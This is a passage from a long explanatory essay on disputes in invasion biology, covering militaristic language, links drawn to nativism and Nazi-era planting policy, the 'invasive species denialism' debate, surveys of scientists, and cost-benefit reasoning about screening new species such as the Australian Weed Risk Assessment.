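In *The Invasive Ideology*, Chew and Carroll make a related complaint about treating plants and insects as if they "collectively had it in for us". They don't think people need science's help to demonise the unfamiliar, and they worry that scientists who try to provoke alarm do worse science.

### How military is the writing?

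Ecologists in other fields also write about "natural enemies" and "defences", so invasion biologists' use of military words doesn't show that they use more of them than other ecologists do. Janovsky and Larson (2019) compared the two groups in *Does invasive species research use more militaristic language than other ecology*. (This is Eric Larson of the University of Illinois, not Brendon Larson, who wrote *The war of the roses*.) They sampled articles on invasive species and on other topics from basic and applied journals of ecology and conservation biology. All the lead authors worked in the United States, so that the study could compare years when the country was at peace with years when it was in conflict.

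The share of articles with any military language did not differ significantly between invasive species research and other research, but articles on invasive species used such language more often per article. The critics are therefore right that the field's writing is more military than that of neighbouring fields, though only in degree.

A count of words can't show why researchers use them. An article that tests the enemy release hypothesis will repeat the word "enemy" many times without urging anyone to fight a species. Janovsky and Larson found that basic science journals were more likely than applied ones to contain military language. If researchers used such language mainly to rally support for control, we might expect it to be more common in applied journals, which are aimed at managers.

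They also found no significant effect of time period. At least for the frequency of military words, this counts against Brendon Larson's suggestion that the political climate after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had influenced how biologists write. An earlier influence is still possible. *Parallels and discrepancies between non‐native species introductions and human migration* notes that military language was common throughout ecology in the decades after the two world wars.

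Writers may also choose military words because of what they already plan to do. Golebie and colleagues cite research on coastal restoration managers who did not use military framing, because they were not trying to eradicate anything. Their goal seems to have shaped their language, while Larson is mostly concerned with the reverse.

### Does the wording change what readers think?

Only a few experiments have tested this, and most did not vary the words critics object to most, such as "war" and "enemy".

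Kohl, Collins and Eichholz (2020), in *Metaphor, Trust and Support for Non-native Species Control*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,042 American residents to test whether the word "invasive" makes people more willing to support control. The word had a small effect on support for two of three control methods and no detectable effect on the third. Trust in government predicted support for all three. People preferred gene editing to poison.

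Even the small effect may not be due to the metaphor. Many people use "invasive" to mean that a species does harm, so readers who see the word may infer that the species is harmful. It's reasonable to be more willing to control a harmful species than one that merely comes from abroad. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling every reader what damage the species does and varying only the label.

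Hart and Larson (2014), in *Communicating About Invasive Species*, tested a different choice of words. They described tamarisk and garlic mustard to 456 people either as "drivers" that cause ecological damage or as "passengers" that spread because the environment has changed. The driver description made readers see a greater risk to humans and the environment, and those who saw a greater risk were more willing to act. It also made readers feel less personally responsible, but only if the text did not mention that people had introduced the plant.

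The result on responsibility supports Brendon Larson, who co-wrote the study, but it also suggests that a writer can fix the problem with one sentence about how the plant arrived. The result on risk is more troubling because the less accurate description apparently made people more willing to act. The evidence in the previous section suggests that tamarisk was largely a passenger along altered rivers. A campaign that judges its leaflets by how many volunteers they recruit would have some reason to keep using that description.

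The closest thing to a test of military language was a set of Facebook advertisements about zebra mussels. For *Testing Message Frames and Metaphors on Social Media*, Shaw and Campbell wrote five versions, each with its own artwork, and showed them to more than 270,000 people in Wisconsin interested in boating or fishing. They recorded the cost per click, so a lower cost means the advertisement attracted people more efficiently.

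| Version | Slogan | Cost per click, women | Cost per click, men |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Science | "Just the facts" | $0.79 | $0.56 |
| Nativist | "Keep 'em out" | $0.88 | $0.68 |
| Militaristic | "Stop the invasion" | $0.91 | $0.54 |
| Protective | "Take care of your lake" | $1.00 | $0.91 |
| Hitchhiker | "Stop aquatic hitchhikers" | $1.10 | $0.91 |

In the full analysis, neither the militaristic nor the nativist version significantly outperformed the science version on clicks, comments or shares. Wisconsin Sea Grant's *New research provides guidance for effective public messaging about invasive species prevention* concludes that a factual message will in general always do at least as well as those two. That conclusion is too broad to draw from a single test, and the slides show that the science version did worse on reactions from men, with an average of 13 in each round, compared with about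 33 for the nativist version and 31 for the militaristic one. Shaw and Campbell add that the more controversial versions started conversations, though not always the ones they wanted.

The advertisements differed in their pictures as well as their slogans, so the effect of the slogans alone is unknown. Clicks also measure only attention, while the campaign aimed to get boaters to clean their boats. Still, the result fits a study of more than 400,000 Facebook posts by North American organisations, which found that neither military nor xenophobic language was associated with more engagement.

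So campaigners who use military language to win support have little evidence that they need it. But there is also little evidence that it does harm. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether they stopped trusting scientists, which is the effect Larson worries about most.

They also tested the public, but the charge is that language distorts the work of researchers. The most direct evidence about researchers is still the comparison by Warren and colleagues, in which articles that opened with a stock warning were no more likely than others to report that the invader had won.

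### Native plants and nationalism

The second charge relies heavily on German history. *The Myth of Plant-Invaded Gardens and Landscapes* (Gröning and Wolschke-Bulmahn, 2010) traces the fashion for native planting in Germany to the early 20th-century landscape architect Willy Lange. Lange wanted "nature gardens" that followed ecological principles, blended into the surrounding landscape and favoured native plants. He also wanted them to be German. He rejected the idea that art could be international, thought the German people were rooted in their soil, and saw clipped hedges and formal layouts as the mark of less developed cultures.

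Under the Nazis, ideas like these became part of state policy. From 1934, Alwin Seifert, who attacked the use of non-native plants, led a group of officials who oversaw the effects of public works on the landscape. Landscape architects later planned an ideal German landscape for the parts of Poland that Germany had annexed. In 1942 a team of botanists in Saxony called for a war of extermination against small balsam, a woodland flower from Central Asia, and compared this war to the fight against Bolshevism.

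Gröning and Wolschke-Bulmahn had first presented this history to American readers in 1992, in *Landscape Journal*, as background to what they called a mania for native plants in modern Germany. Sorvig (1994) replied in the same journal that their attempt to link ecologists with fascism was fallacious and reflected a prejudice against ecological design. He also argued that there were rational reasons to plant natives. Gröning and Wolschke-Bulmahn kept making the comparison, and *The Native Plant Enthusiasm* extends it to garden design in the United States.

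Some of their own evidence suggests that the distinction between native and foreign plants doesn't have to be nationalist. In 1629 the English botanist John Parkinson separated "English flowers" from "outlandish" ones without hostility, and pointed out that most of the English ones had come from abroad. The botanical garden in Breslau, which opened a section on plant geography in 1851, displayed plants from fourteen regions of the world and none from Germany. Botanists had therefore been sorting plants by origin long before Lange made it a matter of national pride.

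Banu Subramaniam, a biologist who became a scholar of women's studies, compared American writing about foreign plants with writing about immigrants in a 2001 essay, "The Aliens Have Landed!". Subramaniam found the same themes in both, such as newcomers who arrive in great numbers, breed too fast and push out the locals. She argued that panic about foreign species draws on anxiety about immigration, and that blaming these species distracts people from domestic causes of damage, such as habitat destruction. She did not deny that some introduced species do harm.

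In *Confronting introduced species*, Simberloff (2003) concedes that the Nazi drive against foreign plants was related to the campaign against people the Nazis considered non-Aryan, and that some American garden writers of the early 20th century used nativist language. He also accepts that nobody can prove that a particular judgement about a plant's beauty is free of xenophobia.

But he argues that such cases tell us little about invasion biologists. These biologists say they want to prevent ecological and economic harm, as their predecessors did a century ago, and since the harm is easy to document, he sees no need to look for a hidden motive. He complains that critics who look for one often ignore the harm.

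This is a good reply to anyone who thinks xenophobia explains the whole field, because conservationists also act against native species that threaten rare ones. For example, managers have trapped cowbirds, native birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests, to protect the southwestern willow flycatcher. But Simberloff goes too far when he says the claim that people target introduced species in general has no factual basis. The survey described earlier found that many invasion biologists disliked exotic species as such, though that dislike need not come from xenophobia.

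Some critics now apply the charge to particular programmes. According to *Open border ecosystems*, Daniel Ramp, director of the Centre for Compassionate Conservation in Sydney, argues that Australia's campaign against feral cats rests on xenophobia and unexamined stigmas about invasive species. Someone who doesn't care where cats come from could still support the campaign, because cats are common worldwide and many of the marsupials they eat live only in Australia. The same person might reasonably object to the killing out of concern for the cats, without comparing them to immigrants.

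The historical cases also can't show that concern about introduced species makes people more hostile to immigrants. Lange and the Saxon botanists held nationalist views about both people and plants, and their nationalism could have produced both sets of views. To show that views about plants influence views about people, researchers would have to find that those who read about invasive species became less friendly to immigrants than those who read about something else.

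There is better evidence that the comparison puts people off. Shaw and Campbell mention an urban gardening project whose participants refused to plant only native species because they wanted the garden to reflect the diversity of their neighbourhood. Larson reports that some Indigenous people take offence at talk of invasive species because it draws attention away from the people who invaded their lands. A conservation group that needs these people's help has a practical reason to choose other words, even if nobody in the group is xenophobic.

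### When does a claim's history matter?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to link smoking with lung cancer, and the regime campaigned against tobacco partly for reasons of racial hygiene, but smoking does cause lung cancer. Likewise, even if every biologist on Guam had hated foreign snakes, birds would still have disappeared from each part of the island in the order that the snakes reached it.

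In *'Heretical' ecological views must be logical and cogent to merit publication*, Simberloff accuses Mark Sagoff of reasoning this way. Sagoff had complained that scientific journals would not print his arguments, and he blamed scientists' psychology, perhaps including xenophobia, instead of considering that his data or arguments might be weak. Simberloff comes close to the same mistake when he says that non-scientists with heretical views commonly react by seeing a conspiracy. Journals could have rejected good arguments for bad reasons, and the way to find out is to read the arguments.

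A person's motives matter when we have to take their word for something. Julie Savidge's evidence about the snake included putting quail in traps, a test anyone could repeat. When a botanist says that a foreign shrub spoils the character of a valley, there is no such test, and it's fair to ask whether the botanist would say the same about a native shrub that looked identical. Much of the evidence in invasion biology lies between the two. The lists of invasive American plants, for instance, relied partly on descriptions of impact that nobody had measured, so the attitudes of the people who wrote those descriptions should affect how much we trust the lists.

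Language and attitudes can also affect which questions researchers ask. A biologist who thinks of tamarisk as an invader will probably measure how it affects the river, while one who thinks of it as a passenger will probably measure how the dam had already changed the river. Both sets of measurements may be accurate, but if most biologists think of tamarisk as an invader, the literature will contain many studies of damage by tamarisk and few of damage by dams. The mostly negative framing of research papers may result from such an imbalance.

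Military language could also have an effect through funding. Larson notes that the Bush administration moved part of APHIS into the new Department of Homeland Security, and suggests that biologists who spoke of a war on invasive species may have helped associate them with national security. The Union of Concerned Scientists feared that a department focused on terrorism would neglect pests and weeds. But the government was combining many kinds of border inspectors at the time, so those who search luggage for insects would probably have been moved regardless of the language biologists used.

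### Changing the words

In 2004, Robert Colautti and Hugh MacIsaac proposed the most thorough replacement, a scheme that describes populations by numbered stages, from 0 for a population in its original range to V for one that is widespread and dominant in a new place. A widespread but rare population is at stage IVa, and a dominant one confined to a few places is at stage IVb. The numbers have no military or national associations and are more precise than "invasive". But "stage IVb" means nothing to someone who hasn't read the paper, and most ecologists kept writing "invasive".

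*Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science* is less ambitious. It reviews terms such as "alien", "exotic", "naturalised" and "pest" and keeps three: "non-native", "established non-native" and "invasive non-native". Biologists would also record how each population arrived and where its species comes from. The proposal includes translations into 28 other languages, which would help a Polish and a Portuguese biologist be sure they mean the same thing. Vilizzi et al. (2025), in *To be, or not to be, a non-native species in non-English languages*, examine how the three terms work in those languages. Larson would still object to the proposal because it keeps the word "invasive".

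Others want to replace the word "invasive". Horizons' *Invasive species* reports that the linguists Hugo Caviola and Claudia Keller suggested terms such as "displaced" and "potentially harmful" species. Neither is obviously better. "Displaced" suggests refugees, so it keeps the comparison with human migration, and "potentially harmful" describes nearly every species. Janovsky and Eric Larson defend "invasive" as a useful label for introduced species that spread or do harm, although they find talk of a "war" distasteful. Larson's suggestions have similar problems. He proposes thinking of introduced species as a disease, which people also tend to "fight", or as "symbionts" that live alongside us, which fits house sparrows better than the brown tree snake.

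Researchers now also study the disagreement over language. In 2024 the journal *BioScience* published a review of the field's most polarised issues by Simone Guareschi and colleagues. The team, which included ecologists and a political geographer who studies nationalism, called for work across disciplines.

Changing the names of individual species has been easier. The Entomological Society of America dropped "gypsy moth" in 2021 because many Romani people consider "gypsy" a slur. In 2022 it adopted "spongy moth", which refers to the insect's sponge-like egg masses. The change caused researchers little disruption because the scientific name, *Lymantria dispar*, stayed the same. Lower and Campbell's *Alien Language* discusses such names as part of the wider problem of how to talk about invasive species.

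"Asian carp" is a similar case. Asian businesspeople arriving at Minneapolis airport once saw a sign that read "Kill Asian Carp". In 2014 Minnesota's legislators told state agencies to write "invasive carp" instead. The new name no longer refers to a group of people, but it uses "invasive", the word that critics of military language most want to replace.

New terms may also take on the negative associations of the old ones. Shaw and Campbell mention then-unfinished research by Julian Olden which suggested that calling a species non-native at all leads readers to assume it does harm. If that is right, a biologist who writes "non-native" to sound neutral will still have to state explicitly when a species is harmless.

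## Are the critics denying science?

Critics accuse invasion biologists of letting hostile language and attitudes distort their research. Some defenders respond that certain critics reject well-established facts about introduced species, much as other people reject climate science.

Russell and Blackburn named the charge in 2017 in *The rise of invasive species denialism*. They defined science denialism as "the rejection of undisputed scientific facts" and contrasted it with ordinary debate, which arises because scientific results are always somewhat uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Those who believe invasive species aren't a problem* reports that Russell compared the deniers to the tobacco lobby. Invasion biologists regularly ask governments to restrict trade in plants and animals, so some people have a financial reason to doubt them.

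Four rebuttals appeared in the same journal that year, three of them by people who had signed the 2011 comment in *Nature*. In the fourth and most conciliatory, *Disagreement About Invasive Species Does Not Equate to Denialism*, Crowley, Hinchliffe and colleagues (2017) agreed that scientists should challenge anyone who misreports evidence, but thought Russell and Blackburn had blurred the line between denial and honest disagreement. Other critics pointed out that the evidence for a rise in denialism was anecdotal. Russell and Blackburn (2017), in *Invasive alien species*, replied that they had not meant to be provocative, but maintained that denial was increasing.

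### Seventy-seven examples

In *The exponential growth of invasive species denialism*, Ricciardi and Ryan (2017) tried to supply the missing evidence. They searched academic databases and Google's news archive for 1990 to 2016 and listed 77 articles, books and broadcasts that they judged wholly or partly denialist. The earliest was from 1994, and only five appeared in natural science journals. They left out most blogs and searched mainly in English, so they considered the count too low.

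They then fitted a curve to the number of items per year, $y$, where $x$ is the number of years since 1990:

$$y = e^{0.18x - 2.10}$$

The number doubles each time $0.18x$ grows by $\ln 2$, which takes

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.18} \approx 3.9 \text{ years}$$

On this curve, about one item appeared every three years in the mid-1990s, and about 13 appeared in 2016 alone.

Ricciardi and Ryan counted an item if it ignored or denied scientific facts and made claims that peer-reviewed research had already refuted. They also counted items that presented such claims as equal to the mainstream view. An article could therefore be counted because it quoted both sides, even if the journalist who wrote it had denied nothing.

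### A growing count and a shrinking share

Thirteen items a year could be a lot or a little, depending on how much people were writing about introduced species. Boltovskoy and colleagues entered the same search terms into Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 27,426 works from the same years. The academic items on the list, about a third of the 77, came to roughly 0.2% of these on average, and their share fell over the period. (A third of 77 is 26, which is only 0.1% of 27,426. The 0.2% is probably an average of the yearly shares, which gives extra weight to early years with few publications.)

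A count can rise while its share falls if the total rises faster. Suppose 1 paper in 100 is denialist one year and 10 in 2,000 are denialist some years later. The number has grown tenfold, but the share has halved, from 1% to 0.5%. In general, if all writing on introduced species grows at a rate $g$, then

$$\text{denialist share} \propto e^{(0.18 - g)t}$$

and the share falls whenever $g$ is above 0.18. Boltovskoy and colleagues also searched YouTube, *The New York Times* and *Discover* magazine, where they found 2 items on introduced species from 1990 and 447 from 2016. That works out at a $g$ of about 0.21. It's a rough figure, partly because YouTube did not exist until 2005.

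For judging whether scientists are turning against invasion biology, the share is a better measure than the count, and it gives no sign that they are. Neither number helps much in judging whether the public is hearing bad arguments, because one newspaper essay may have more readers than a thousand journal articles.

Boltovskoy and colleagues also did not check the 27,426 works for critical content, though they expected to find little, since over 95% of the sources were natural science journals. Most articles in such journals report measurements and take no position on the dispute, so the works can't all be counted as support for the defenders.

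Paolucci worked on both this paper and *Origin matters*, so a scientist can evidently produce some of the defenders' favourite evidence and still reject the accusation of denialism.

### A second reading of the list

Neither trend matters unless the 77 items really are denialist. Munro, Steer and Linklater (2019), in *On allegations of invasive species denialism*, re-examined the 75 in English. They used five marks of denialism from a 2009 article by Diethelm and McKee, which Ricciardi and Ryan had reportedly used too: alleging conspiracies, relying on fake experts, selecting evidence, demanding impossible standards of proof, and misrepresenting opponents or arguing fallaciously. Munro, who was new to the debate, read all 75 and judged that none denied a scientific fact. Only five contained passages that might fit any of the marks.

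A few borderline cases cannot explain the gap between seventy-five and five. Part of it probably arose because the two teams were looking for different things. Ricciardi and Ryan would count an article that repeats a refuted claim without mentioning the refutation, but Munro might not, because the writer has not openly denied anything. Munro's unfamiliarity with the debate protected against partisanship, but it also made refuted claims harder to recognise.

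More basically, nobody else can check Ricciardi and Ryan's coding. They published their list of items but not the passages that led them to include each one. When Munro and colleagues asked for those passages, Ricciardi said that no list of them existed and later declined to share Ryan's notes. Munro's team did publish the doubtful passages from their five items, but they relied on a single reader and concede that judging a text for denialism is highly subjective.

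In a better test, several readers would judge a mixture of the listed items and ordinary papers by defenders, with the authors' names removed. This would show whether readers agree with one another and whether critics commit these faults more often than anyone else. Munro and colleagues suspect that critics don't commit them more often.

In *An update on allegations of invasive species denialism* (2024), a two-page letter, Linklater, Steer and Munro argue that the accusations still lack evidence and rigour. They add that being called a denialist can damage a scientist's reputation and job prospects. This risk is a reason to demand good evidence before using the label, but it doesn't affect whether the label is accurate.

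### Where the defenders have a case

The accusation is more convincing when it concerns particular claims. The philosopher Mark Sagoff objected to being on the list, and *Invasive species denialism revisited* (Ricciardi and Ryan, 2018) responded by going through several of his articles.

In 2000, Sagoff wrote that "few—if any" recorded extinctions in the continental United States could be attributed to introduced species. But in 1989, Miller and colleagues had listed 27 extinct species of North American freshwater fish, along with some subspecies. Introduced species had contributed to about 68% of the documented cases. Sagoff could answer that contributing to an extinction is less than causing it, and that the list covers all of North America, not just the United States. Even so, anyone who relied on his article would not have learned of these cases.

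Sagoff also praised zebra mussels for cleaning lakes. They do make the water clearer, and some native fish eat them. But biologists had been reporting since the early 1990s that zebra mussels were wiping out local populations of native mussels. In the Great Lakes, zebra mussels and the related quagga mussels also take nutrients away from the open water, where many fish feed. They have contributed to blooms of toxic algae and to outbreaks of botulism that have killed more than 100,000 water birds since 1999. Ricciardi and Ryan complain that Sagoff kept repeating the benefits and left out the harms.

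In their third example, Sagoff quoted a statement by Downey and Richardson that no native plant is known to have gone extinct solely because of introduced plants. He quoted the words accurately but left out the rest of the sentence, in which they said that introduced plants had pushed native ones part of the way towards extinction.

The journalist Fred Pearce made a more personal charge in a 2015 opinion piece in *New Scientist*. He attacked Clavero and García-Berthou's finding that introduced species were involved in over half of animal extinctions with a known cause, and said the two had been unable to provide details of their analysis. They replied that they had sent him a full list of the species and causes in October 2013. The magazine's online version later dropped the charge, according to Ricciardi and Ryan, who say it was apparently false. If their account is right, Pearce wrongly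 suggested misconduct by two scientists whose data anyone could look up.

These cases support a narrower complaint, that some critics repeat claims without mentioning that others have answered them. Defenders sometimes do this too. *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* (Guiaşu and Tindale, 2023) gives the example of an article by Luque and six co-authors, including Simberloff, which opens by calling invasive species the second-largest threat to biodiversity worldwide. Mark Davis had already criticised the evidence for that ranking in a textbook.

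Ricciardi and Ryan also expect denialism to take "subtle forms". Their examples are writers such as Emma Marris and Chris Thomas, who accept that a few invasions do great damage but play down the general risk and attribute ecologists' concern to emotional bias. This use of the label is too broad. Roughly nine in ten established introduced species have no documented harm, so a person can think the typical one poses little risk without rejecting any evidence. More recently, Haubrock and colleagues have reserved the term for the systematic rejection of evidence, which they distinguish from academic criticism.

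### The argument about fallacies

In 2018, Guiaşu and Tindale, a biologist and a philosopher, examined the logic of the debate in the hope of improving it. Defenders of invasion biology often accuse critics of attacking straw men, and Guiaşu and Tindale argued that defenders sometimes do the same. For example, Richardson and Ricciardi had cited three articles as claiming that species introductions raise biodiversity "and therefore do not merit concern". According to Guiaşu and Tindale, none of the three makes this claim, and one explicitly states that some invasive species damage ecosystems.

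They also accused invasion biologists of "guilt by association". An article about an obscure beetle may open with the brown tree snake, which has nothing in common with the beetle except that people moved both to new places.

Frank and colleagues, including Simberloff, replied that Guiaşu and Tindale had themselves built straw men and chosen evidence selectively. One of their examples was the rusty crayfish, which many biologists blame for the decline of other crayfish in Ontario. Guiaşu and Tindale had cited a survey of 100 Ontario lakes by Edwards and colleagues. The survey found that all seven crayfish species had declined, the rusty crayfish by 91%, and found no sign that introduced crayfish were responsible. Frank's team objected that Guiaşu and Tindale had left out the main cause the survey identified, the smallmouth bass, an introduced predatory fish.

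Guiaşu and Tindale replied in 2023 that Edwards and colleagues had only suggested the bass as a possible cause, alongside rising aluminium and falling calcium in the water. They argued that Frank's team had also been selective, because it mentioned the bass but left out the changes in water chemistry. They added that the bass is native to part of Ontario and perhaps to most of the lakes in the survey.

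Guiaşu and Tindale's main point stands despite the missing evidence, because the bass doesn't show that the rusty crayfish caused the decline. But if people brought the bass to these lakes, an introduced species may have caused some of the decline, and Guiaşu and Tindale should have told readers about it.

The two sides also argued about Young and Larson's survey of invasion biologists. Guiaşu and Tindale had used the even split on whether exotic species are undesirable as evidence against a consensus. Frank's team complained that they had ignored the questions on which most respondents agreed. Guiaşu and Tindale did report one of those, and the result is awkward for the defenders, because the vast majority wanted "more scientific objectivity and less emotional xenophobia" about invasive species.

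Cuthbert and 18 co-authors, again including Simberloff, have since urged journal editors to "reconsider acceptance of denialist essays". Guiaşu and Tindale call this a request for censorship. Editors routinely reject bad papers, and an essay that misreports its sources deserves rejection. But when two teams judged which of the same 75 items were "denialist", they disagreed about at least 70 of them, so editors would do better to check an essay's claims than to rely on the label.

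### What invasion scientists think

*Consensus and controversy in the discipline of invasion science* (Shackleton et al., 2022) reports the largest survey of the field's controversies, covering 698 scientists and practitioners who work on invasive species. Agreement was generally high, but respondents were divided on the claim of invasive species denialism itself. They were also split on several of the critics' main complaints: whether people understate the benefits of invasive species, whether the field's language is too xenophobic, and whether invasive species drive environmental damage or are a side effect of it.

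Shackleton reports that opinions differed most between biologists and social scientists, between academics and practitioners, between people who study plants and people who study mammals, and between Africa and the Global North. Age and gender made little difference.

The survey has two limitations. Shackleton's team recruited people through mailing lists and social media, so those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The team also classed the most divided quarter of topics as polarised, so some topics would have qualified even if respondents had largely agreed on all of them.

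*Diverse views among scientists on non-native species*, by Gbedomon and colleagues, reports a smaller poll that included researchers outside the field. It surveyed 314 researchers, about half of them biologists and the rest social or environmental scientists. Of these, 55% thought that a region's biodiversity should include all its species, native or not, and another 32% would include some introduced species. A majority also wanted to measure the impact of invasive species by their net effects, as critics of the cost estimates had asked.

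Outside universities, "denialism" seems to cover several attitudes. In *From anti-science to environmental nihilism*, Stratton, Mandrak and Klenk interviewed people who work on invasive species around the Great Lakes and sorted the attitudes they described into denialism, cynicism and nihilism. The difference matters for persuasion. An angler who doubts that zebra mussels do harm may need to see the evidence, while one who accepts the harm but thinks it's too late to act needs to hear about control programmes that worked.

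### Facts or values?

Munro and colleagues think the whole quarrel rests on a misunderstanding. In their view, critics accept the facts about introduced species but object to the value judgements attached to them, and some invasion biologists mistake this objection for an attack on their science.

They find three such judgements in the International Union for Conservation of Nature's harm-based definition of "invasive species". The definition treats people as separate from nature, and it requires someone to choose the date at which a species' range was natural and to decide which impacts are negative.

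Some of the dispute fits this diagnosis well. Guiaşu studied two crayfish that biologists consider native to Ontario, one of which seems to be spreading at the other's expense. Nobody campaigns against the spreading native, but conservationists want to control the introduced rusty crayfish when it spreads. Better measurements of crayfish numbers couldn't settle whether that is a double standard.

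Whether there is a consensus also depends partly on the claim. Boltovskoy and colleagues think almost everyone, including those accused of denying science, agrees that introduced species can do serious harm, but they see no consensus that most introduced species are harmful. Someone who disputes the second claim can easily seem to deny the first.

But Munro and colleagues go too far when they say that nobody disputes the facts. Two people could both want the Great Lakes to have as many native fish and birds as possible and still disagree about whether zebra mussels have helped or harmed those animals. Their disagreement would be factual, and only research could settle it. Sagoff's claim that similar proportions of native and introduced species cause harm is also factual, and the American plant counts are strong evidence against it. Gurevitch and Padilla's claim that introduced species played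 a part in fewer than 2% of extinctions was factual too, and it was mistaken.

A factual error is not denialism, however. Gurevitch and Padilla published their figure in a scientific journal, where Clavero and García-Berthou could check and correct it the following year. Critics have also been right when the accepted view was wrong, as with tamarisk's water use. A writer who still quotes the 2% without mentioning the correction, or who still says that a tamarisk tree uses 200 gallons a day, deserves the defenders' complaint.

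## When is it right to act before harm is shown?

A person can accept that most introduced species do no known harm and still want to keep new ones out, because nobody can reliably pick out the few dangerous ones in advance. Their damage may take decades to appear, and by then it may be impossible to remove them or bring back what they destroyed. This is the defenders' strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on what the typical introduced species does.

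In their 2024 reply to Pereyra, Simberloff and colleagues accept that ecologists' knowledge of introduced species has gaps, but they deny that these gaps justify doing nothing. They call "guilty until proven innocent" an imprecise but not inappropriate metaphor for how to treat newly introduced species. They read the IPBES report as urging people to consider the possible harm before introducing a species, not as opposing all introductions.

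The argument leaves open how much people should give up to avoid a possible harm. Almost any new plant could turn out to be a pest, so a government that kept out every plant that might become one would have kept out apple trees. Anyone who wants to act early needs some idea of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what people would give up to prevent it.

### The comparison with skin lesions

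Simberloff and colleagues compare introduced species to actinic keratoses, rough patches on sun-damaged skin. They cite an estimate that 0.6% of these lesions become squamous cell carcinoma each year, and more than half probably disappear without treatment. Most dermatologists still advise treating them immediately, despite the risk of pain, inflammation and scarring, because the cancer can kill. A minority prefer to wait and see whether a lesion progresses. Simberloff and colleagues liken this minority to critics such as Davis, who want evidence of harm before managers act.

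The comparison shows that it can be reasonable to act against something that is probably harmless. It also helps explain why small risks matter when there are many of them. If a patient has 20 keratoses and each has an independent 0.6% chance of progressing this year, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.994^{20} \approx 11\%$$

A country with hundreds of unstudied introduced species is in a similar position, even if each one is very likely to be harmless.

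But an introduced species, unlike a keratosis, may have benefits. Simberloff and colleagues acknowledge that people claim such benefits, but reply that the harm from invasions will greatly exceed them, as with climate change. Even if that is true of invasions as a whole, a particular unstudied species could still do more good than harm.

The two cases differ in other ways. Doctors can estimate how often keratoses become cancerous by following patients, but ecologists have no comparable figure for newly arrived species. The patient who risks a scar also gets the protection from cancer and can refuse treatment, whereas a ban on a garden plant costs nurseries and gardeners money mostly to protect other people. Treating a keratosis rarely harms anything but the surrounding skin, while the beetles released to control tamarisk destroyed an endangered bird's nesting cover.

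The comparison therefore works best when a species that nobody values has a small, new population that a few people could remove in an afternoon. It works less well for a useful plant that a nursery wants to import, and worst for a shrub that already covers much of a state.

### When refusal pays

Suppose officials have to decide whether to admit a species. Let $p$ be the probability that it is harmful, $L$ the loss if they admit it and it is harmful, and $B$ the benefit they forgo if they refuse it and it is harmless. (For a harmful species that also has some use, $L$ is the damage minus the benefit.) Refusal pays when

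$$pL > (1-p)B$$

If $p$ is 50%, refusing the species is the better choice whenever $L$ is larger than $B$. If $p$ is 2%, $L$ has to be more than 49 times $B$. Critics of precaution who point out that few introduced species are harmful, and defenders who point to the enormous damage that some do, are therefore each giving only part of an argument. Even if few species are harmful, the loss from one that is might be hundreds of times the benefit.

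If officials have a screening test, they can do better than treating every species alike. Suppose importers propose 1,000 species, of which 20 are harmful, and the test catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rejected | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Accepted | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 rejections, about 16%, are correct. The screen has the same 10% error rate in both groups, but it wrongly rejects 98 of the 980 harmless species and correctly rejects only 18 of the 20 harmful ones. Ecologists call this the base-rate effect. Rejecting the 116 species is worthwhile if $18L > 98B$, or if $L$ is more than about 5.4 times $B$.

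A screen can be very useful even if most of the species it rejects are harmless. Without it, officials would have to admit all 1,000 species or refuse them all, and refusing them all is worthwhile only if $L$ is more than 49 times $B$. With the screen, only 2 of the 884 accepted species are harmful, so refusing those as well is worthwhile only if $L$ is more than 441 times $B$. Officials should therefore admit everything if $L$ is less than 5.4 times $B$, use the screen if it is between 5.4 and 441 times $B$, and refuse everything if it is higher.

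The example also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a screen's usefulness. This screen classifies 900 of the 1,000 species correctly, or 90%, but an official who admitted every species without checking would be right for 98% of them.

### How well do real screens work?

The best-known screen is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment, which officials use to decide whether to let in a new plant. An assessor answers 49 questions about the plant's geography, biology, ecology and undesirable traits. As *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* explains, a plant that scores below 1 is acceptable, one above 6 is rejected, and one in between needs further evaluation.

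*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared tests of the system in places including Hawaii, Florida and the Czech Republic. On average, the system correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of non-invaders. If it did equally well on the 1,000 species in the example, it would catch 18 harmful species and fail to accept 294 harmless ones. If officials refused all 312, only about 6% of the refusals would be correct, and $L$ would have to be more than 16 times $B$ to justify them.

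That is the worst case, since some of the 294 would go to further evaluation and might then get in. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon 2008) reports that a second, shorter screen cut the share of undecided plants from 27% to 10%. Gordon also tried the system on 100 plant species introduced to the United States since 1995, using only information from outside the continental United States. It accepted more than 70 of them, rejected fewer than 10 and left about 20 for further evaluation. Importers might therefore lose fewer plants than they fear. But the plants had arrived too recently for anyone to know whether the system had rejected the right ones.

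Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune warned about the base-rate effect in "When to ignore advice" (1999). Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, uses this effect to explain why some ecologists report impressive accuracy while another, Crawley, called attempts to predict invasions futile. Both can be right, because a screen may recognise nearly all the weeds even though most of the plants it flags are harmless.

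Lonsdale also doubts that the tests were rigorous enough. Researchers have sometimes tested a screen on plants from the same group they used to design it, or on plants the assessors already knew were weeds. They may also have used descriptions of how a plant grows where it is introduced, free of its usual pests. An official assessing a new import knows only how it behaves in its native range, where it may look much less vigorous. These flaws would make the screens look better than they are. On the other hand, some plants that count as false alarms today may become invasive in a hundred years. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* adds that the tests differed in the proportion of weeds among test species and in how much evidence assessors needed to answer a question.

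*Weed risk assessment* (2012) is more pessimistic and calls the predictive value of such systems questionable. It suggests that even improved versions may do no better than checking whether a plant has invaded other places and whether the climate suits it.

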